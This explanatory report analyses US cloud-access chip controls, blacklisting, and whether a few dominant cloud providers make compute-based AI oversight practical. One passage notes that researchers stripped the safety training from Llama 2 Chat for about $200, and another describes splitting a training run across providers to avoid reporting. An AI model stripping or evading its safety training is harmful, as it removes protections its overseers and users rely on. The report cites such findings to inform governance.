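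BIS's own conduct supports the doubters. It had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control access to chips through the cloud. It would hardly have needed the bill if the 2018 law had clearly given it this power, though the agency might reply that it only wanted to remove any doubt. WilmerHale also notes that BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and sees this as evidence that officials disagreed over whether to issue it.

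Lawyers object even more to BIS's claim that the October 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" in China already covered data centres where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the total compute. BIS adds that companies that broke this rule should report themselves.

A hypothetical Thai operator imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 for a contract to rent 1,200 of them to a Chinese laboratory. Based on the 2009 and 2014 guidance, its lawyers could have advised that renting was legal. BIS now holds that the import needed a licence from the start. The operator must either report itself for something it thought was allowed or hope that nobody investigates.

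National Law Review mocks this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Both write for companies that may face penalties, so they have reason to look for weaknesses. BIS can also reasonably say that a cluster bought to serve one customer is "for" that customer. But it did not say so clearly in 2023, and its red-flag warning of May 2025 is hard to reconcile with the claim. If renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company already required a licence, suppliers needed BIS to say so plainly more than they needed advice to look for military uses.

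Doubts about the rule may matter less for future business than for past contracts. A data centre operator could challenge the rule and win, but while waiting for a decision it would have to do without the newest American chips or find a supplier willing to take the risk.

### Would Congress settle the question?

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

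Once passed into law, the act would answer the objection that BIS lacks authority over remote access, but it would not show that BIS had that authority in 2023. If anything, a new law would help the Thai operator argue that its contract had been legal.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, relies on voluntary reporting, which would cost providers less and avoid most of the dispute over authority. But providers with the most to hide would be the least likely to report, so the bill could do more to inform the government about ordinary cloud users than to stop a determined customer.

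### Refusing a company by name

The US can also refuse a particular company through the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers generally need a licence to send American technology to a listed company, however small the quantity. The US added Megaspeed and its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, to the list five days after the remote-access rule took effect.

If the reports about Speedmatrix's work for Alibaba are right, the new rule would require a licence for any cluster of 758 or more H100s that Speedmatrix rented to Alibaba. On BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, the original shipments may have needed a licence too, if Alibaba was the main user. To prove either point, BIS would have to show who used the chips and how many they used. Blacklisting avoids most of this work, because suppliers only have to check whether a customer is on the list.

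The owners of a blacklisted company can start another under a different name. Customer checks that trace ownership are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the operator is honest and the ownership records are accurate. Blacklisting and customer checks therefore depend on each other. BIS can list a company quickly once it has been identified, but it needs suppliers and data centres to find the owners' next company.

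Suppliers can also impose their own conditions. Nvidia has reportedly refused to supply buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This condition resembles BIS's test for a data centre's main user, but it gives very different results from the government's 12 million TPP threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition, although this is more than six times what the government allows without a licence. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to Chinese companies would be within the government's limit but fail Nvidia's test. It could not apply for a licence to overcome Nvidia's refusal, and few other companies could sell it comparable chips.

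## Does concentration make oversight easier?

People who want to oversee AI through cloud providers hope to use the same kind of concentration that lets Nvidia set conditions for its buyers. A government that wants to know who is developing dangerous AI would rather question a few large companies than thousands of small ones. The argument has four premises:

1. Developing dangerous AI takes a lot of compute.
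2. Most of that compute comes from a few providers.
3. Those providers can recognise the customers that matter.
4. They will act on what they find.

All four have to be true of the same project. Suppose that 90% of dangerous projects need a lot of compute, 90% of those get it from a large provider, the provider recognises 90% of those, and it acts against 90% of the ones it recognises. Providers would then stop

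0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

of dangerous projects. At 70% for each step, they would stop only 24%. The percentages are invented, but they show how quickly a few modest weaknesses add up.

### Why watch chips instead of data or algorithms?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the inputs to AI on four properties and argue that compute is the easiest to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they need tens of megawatts of power and buildings the size of several football fields. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

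| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings reflect the judgement of Sastry and colleagues, but the contrast with algorithms is convincing. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Anyone can easily copy a published method, while two developers cannot use the same chip's full capacity at once. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground, and that finding one does not reveal which models run there.

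Concentration is greatest among chip makers. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips. A government could therefore track chips through the companies that make them, even if thousands of companies rented them out.

### Does dangerous development need a lot of compute?

The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Developers paid for this growth because larger training runs reliably produced better models. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable general models, the first developers to build models with those abilities will need very large clusters.

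Sastry and colleagues also give counterexamples. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. At 40% utilisation, 33 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in 90 days for about $210,000. AlphaFold 2 is a useful scientific tool, but a later model trained on biological data might help someone identify a new pathogen. Researchers have also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

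Using more computing power after training can also make up for using less during training. Goemans and colleagues report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using about twice as many tokens.

Sastry and colleagues reply that any given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach, while the newest models keep getting more expensive. This is a good answer for abilities that only the newest models have. But the falling costs also mean that oversight of large clusters can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. They suggest using the delay, and the largest clusters, to develop defences.

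### Does most of it come from a few providers?

The technology blog Interconnected compared clouds with banks shortly before President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The United States had more than 4,000 banks, 36 of them with assets above $100 billion. The blog listed only seven American clouds that mattered for AI, including CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, and described this small number as a great advantage for enforcement.

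Epoch AI estimates that five companies still own 71% of AI compute. The other 29% matters more to an overseer than its size suggests, because a developer needs only one company with enough chips. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had six times the 32,500 H100s needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Google and Meta also use much of their share of the 71% for their own models, so no outside provider can check that work.

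The argument also assumes that the overseer has authority over the providers. Interconnected left out Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent because American regulators have no authority over them. A few providers dominate the market that the US can regulate, but a developer could avoid all of them if a Chinese cloud provider accepted it as a customer.

### Can providers recognise the customers that matter?

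Providers know how many chips a customer rents but usually not what the customer's model is for, so they have to decide which customers to scrutinise based on how much they rent or who they are. Interconnected argues for using identity, because a terrorist group's small job would matter more than a bank's large one. It proposes constantly checking customer lists against the US government's blacklists and automatically reporting any unknown customer that suddenly starts using AI chips. Automatic reporting might identify shell companies, but it would also flag many start-ups.

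Heim and colleagues propose the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients. A provider might commission an intelligence report to find out who ultimately owns a customer. This is expensive, but few customers need enough compute for a frontier model.

Goemans and colleagues suggest combining weak signals. For example, if an automated filter flags a customer's content as possibly dangerous and that customer's inference use rises sharply, the provider might inspect selected logs, unless the customer is verified and has a legitimate reason for the work. They caution that nobody has studied in depth whether such monitoring is commercially, technically or legally feasible. Critics have said that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules.

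Concentration helps less here than it might seem, because a smaller cloud company can read the same ownership records as a large one and count its chips just as accurately. Large clouds do have experienced compliance departments, partly because banks are among their customers.

### Will they act on what they find?

Microsoft enforced its own terms of service when it disabled services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry in 2025, but only after journalists had reported the problem. Sastry and colleagues, who expect providers to be too generous with access because they profit from it, want regulators to set the conditions and providers to enforce them.

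How strong the temptation is depends on how scarce chips are. At $2.95 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would bring the provider about $207 million in revenue. In a shortage, the provider can refuse the customer and rent most of the chips to others who are waiting. If it has chips to spare, refusing the customer may lose it the whole sum.

A provider's other interests can matter more than the rent. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by January 2025. If stopping a training run lowered the value of that stake by 5%, Amazon would lose $400 million, almost twice the rent, and could not recover it by finding another customer. Heim and colleagues warn that partners like these have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress.

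If the customer is a rival, the provider has the opposite incentive. It could repeatedly demand more documents, or use the information to plan its own products. Google has both incentives with Anthropic, since it has invested in the company, rents it compute and develops a competing model. It would be unwise to assume that these incentives cancel out.

When Google trains a model on its own chips, the same managers can influence both the training schedule and the report about it. There is no customer to complain about an unfair decision, and no supplier sends a separate bill.

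These conflicts need different remedies. A rival needs a right of appeal to someone other than the provider, and the provider's product teams should not see the rival's records. For partners and for companies that supply themselves, Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny and, later, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. A company that broke the rules could lose its operating licence or its supply of advanced chips. They also suggest using competition law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

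### Do large providers already have too much power?

In *Computational Power and AI* (AI Now Institute, 2023), Vipra and Myers West see the same concentration as the problem. They argue that control of compute affects who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. In their view, hyperscalers have a reason to promote ever larger models because these use capacity in data centres the companies have already paid for. The paper proposes competition enforcement and notes that governments have used non-discrimination rules against monopolies over other infrastructure.

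Much of Vipra and Myers West's evidence comes from companies and the press. An investment firm reported that some companies had spent more than 80% of their capital on compute. Google claimed that 70% of generative-AI start-ups used its cloud, a figure they tell readers to treat with caution. Microsoft was reportedly rationing its own hardware. This is good evidence of economic dependence during a shortage, and the 2026 shortage suggests that the problem was not temporary. The evidence of political power is weaker.

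Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, considers Amazon, Google and Microsoft to be political leaders that can control nearly every organisation and country that relies on AI, according to Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*. In *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, a review of her 2026 book, Christiaens explains that the companies could do this without ownership because they coordinate many organisations that are independent only in name. Rikap doubts that cheaper models will weaken the three companies. In a 2025 briefing listed in *AI & Tech*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, she argues that US cloud companies benefit even from DeepSeek's success.

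Verso Books' page for *The Rulers* describes the book's evidence as 112 interviews at the world's largest companies and data on venture capital, acquisitions, open-source software, AI conferences and patents. This material is well suited to tracing influence over start-ups and research, and the conditions that the FTC found in cloud partnerships also fit the book's theory. But influence over a laboratory falls far short of control over a state. OpenAI renegotiated its exclusive contract with Microsoft, and British and European regulators are investigating companies that are said to control them.

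Sastry and colleagues share some of these fears. They warn that companies might capture the regulator, that governments might use the same controls to suppress dissent, and that a threshold meant for a few laboratories could eventually burden much of the industry. They recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, allowing appeals to the courts and exempting small-scale computing. Such an exemption is practical because data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. The paper has its strongest evidence on the supply chain and presents many of its policy ideas as exploratory. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such policies would affect.

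Sastry and colleagues add that cloud companies did not seem to be using their position for political purposes in 2024, though they might in future. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a provider able to enforce an export control could also help users govern a shared computing resource. How a provider uses this power depends on who sets the rules. Still, a government that relies on three companies as its inspectors has a new reason not to break them up.

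Other countries may object to oversight through American companies even if Americans accept it, because it gives the US government more influence than the governments of most of those companies' customers have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such conflicts over privacy and sovereignty as structural, meaning better engineering alone will not resolve them.

### Who should keep the records?

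A government can ask the developer to report its training runs, ask the provider to report its customers, or require an independent audit. In the table, each party is assumed to be legally responsible for its own statements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the detailed records? | Who is liable for a false or missing report? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The developer | The developer | Nobody else has checked the figures |
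| Provider reports to a regulator | The provider, with a summary at the regulator | The provider, and the developer if it misled the provider | The provider may have a stake in the developer |
| Independent audit | Developer and provider, with access for the auditor | Both for their records, the auditor for careless or dishonest work | The auditor needs legal access and independent funding |

Under ordinary cloud contracts, by contrast, providers keep the benefits of control and pass much of the legal responsibility to customers, according to the legal scholar Cobbe, cited in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). Under a reporting law, the regulator could hold the provider responsible whatever the contract said. But the contract might still require the customer to reimburse the provider for any fine, which would weaken the provider's reason to be careful, so the law would also have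 to forbid such clauses.

Self-reporting and provider reports work better together. If a developer declares half as much compute as its provider's records suggest, the regulator can investigate the discrepancy. But when Google is both developer and provider, agreement between the two reports proves little because both come from the same company. An auditor would need outside evidence, such as chip sales or electricity use. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks and a registry of chip sales. Google designs its own TPUs, so the registry would need figures from the factories that make them.

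A regulator that collects everyone's records creates a new security risk. Sastry and colleagues expect foreign spies and competitors to target those records, and warn that even an official who moves to a rival laboratory could take valuable knowledge with them.

### Do competition policy and oversight conflict?

They conflict most clearly over costs. Suppose identity checks, secure records and audits cost every provider $5 million a year. That is 5% of annual revenue for a provider that takes in $100 million. Synergy's figures suggest that AWS had revenue of about $36 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the same $5 million would be less than 0.004% of its annual revenue. Interconnected supported customer checks, but warned that such rules could make the big companies bigger and pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. Goemans and colleagues similarly warn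 that licences for AI companies may favour established firms.

A sensible size threshold removes much of this conflict. A provider with 500 H100s cannot host a frontier run by itself, so the law could exempt it from everything except a basic identity check. Rules that treat companies differently by nationality, such as the US licence exemption for American-owned data centres, are harder to defend on these grounds.

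If competition law stops cloud providers from comparing records to find a training run split between them, each could report separately to a regulator, which would compare the records without revealing any provider's customers to the others.

In other respects the two policies support each other. Looser partnerships would give developers more choice and providers less reason to protect a particular laboratory. Easier switching helps customers who were wrongly refused service, but it also lets those who were rightly refused move to another provider. A refusal then works only if the other providers must apply the same rule.

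### Three providers, thirty providers or many owners?

Suppose a developer wants to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by splitting its 32,500 H100s equally among all the providers in the market. The table compares three markets, each with providers of equal size.

| | Three providers | Thirty providers with a common reporting duty | 300 independent owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at each | 10,833 | 1,083 | 108 |
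| Projects as small as this that would also need reporting | Very large training runs | Medium-sized training runs | SmolLM3 (384 chips) and Swallow (256) |
| Pairs of companies that would have to compare records | 3 | 435 | 44,850 |
| Reports needed if a regulator compares them | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| Share of the market that one refusal closes | One third | One thirtieth | One three-hundredth |

A regulator could easily handle one report from each of 30 providers, but the providers could not realistically compare records among themselves, because there would be 435 pairs. The regulator would need a lower reporting threshold than with three providers. It would also need a common way to identify customers, because otherwise the same developer could appear under 30 different names. With 300 providers, the threshold would have to be so low that the regulator would receive reports on ordinary research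 projects.

Identity checks, record keeping, capacity limits and appeals therefore depend more on common rules than on a small number of firms. Interconnected used the number of American banks to show how convenient the cloud market is to oversee, but that number also shows that thousands of companies can follow a common duty to check their customers. Thirty cloud providers would be fewer than the 36 largest banks.

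Having only a few firms to oversee mainly makes oversight faster and inspections cheaper. A government can call three companies in a morning and ask them to drop a customer, without passing a law or publishing a reason. That would be useful in an emergency, but the customer would have little chance to defend itself and almost no other providers to turn to.

More providers also make it more likely that at least one will ignore the rules. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 14% with three providers and 79% with thirty. However, with equal market shares, a provider that ignored the rules would control a third of the market in the first case and a thirtieth in the second. Regulators would have to concentrate their inspections on companies with enough chips to host a large training run alone.

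If the thirty providers are in different countries, those countries need compatible rules. Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering. They expect some governments to offer weak oversight to attract data centres, much as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes. The US and its allies could refuse to supply advanced chips to those countries. That threat depends on there being only a few chip makers, so it would work just as well if there were hundreds of cloud companies.

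Oversight is hardest when the chips have many independent owners. A chip registry might show who had bought each group of 108 chips, but not that all 300 owners were training the same model. An inspector would do better to look for whoever runs the kind of central service that open community runs have so far relied on. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* adds that a shared computing resource needs monitoring and graduated sanctions. Members might first warn a rule-breaker, then reduce its computing time and finally expel it. This could work in a group that wants to follow rules, but it would not stop 300 owners who had agreed to break them.
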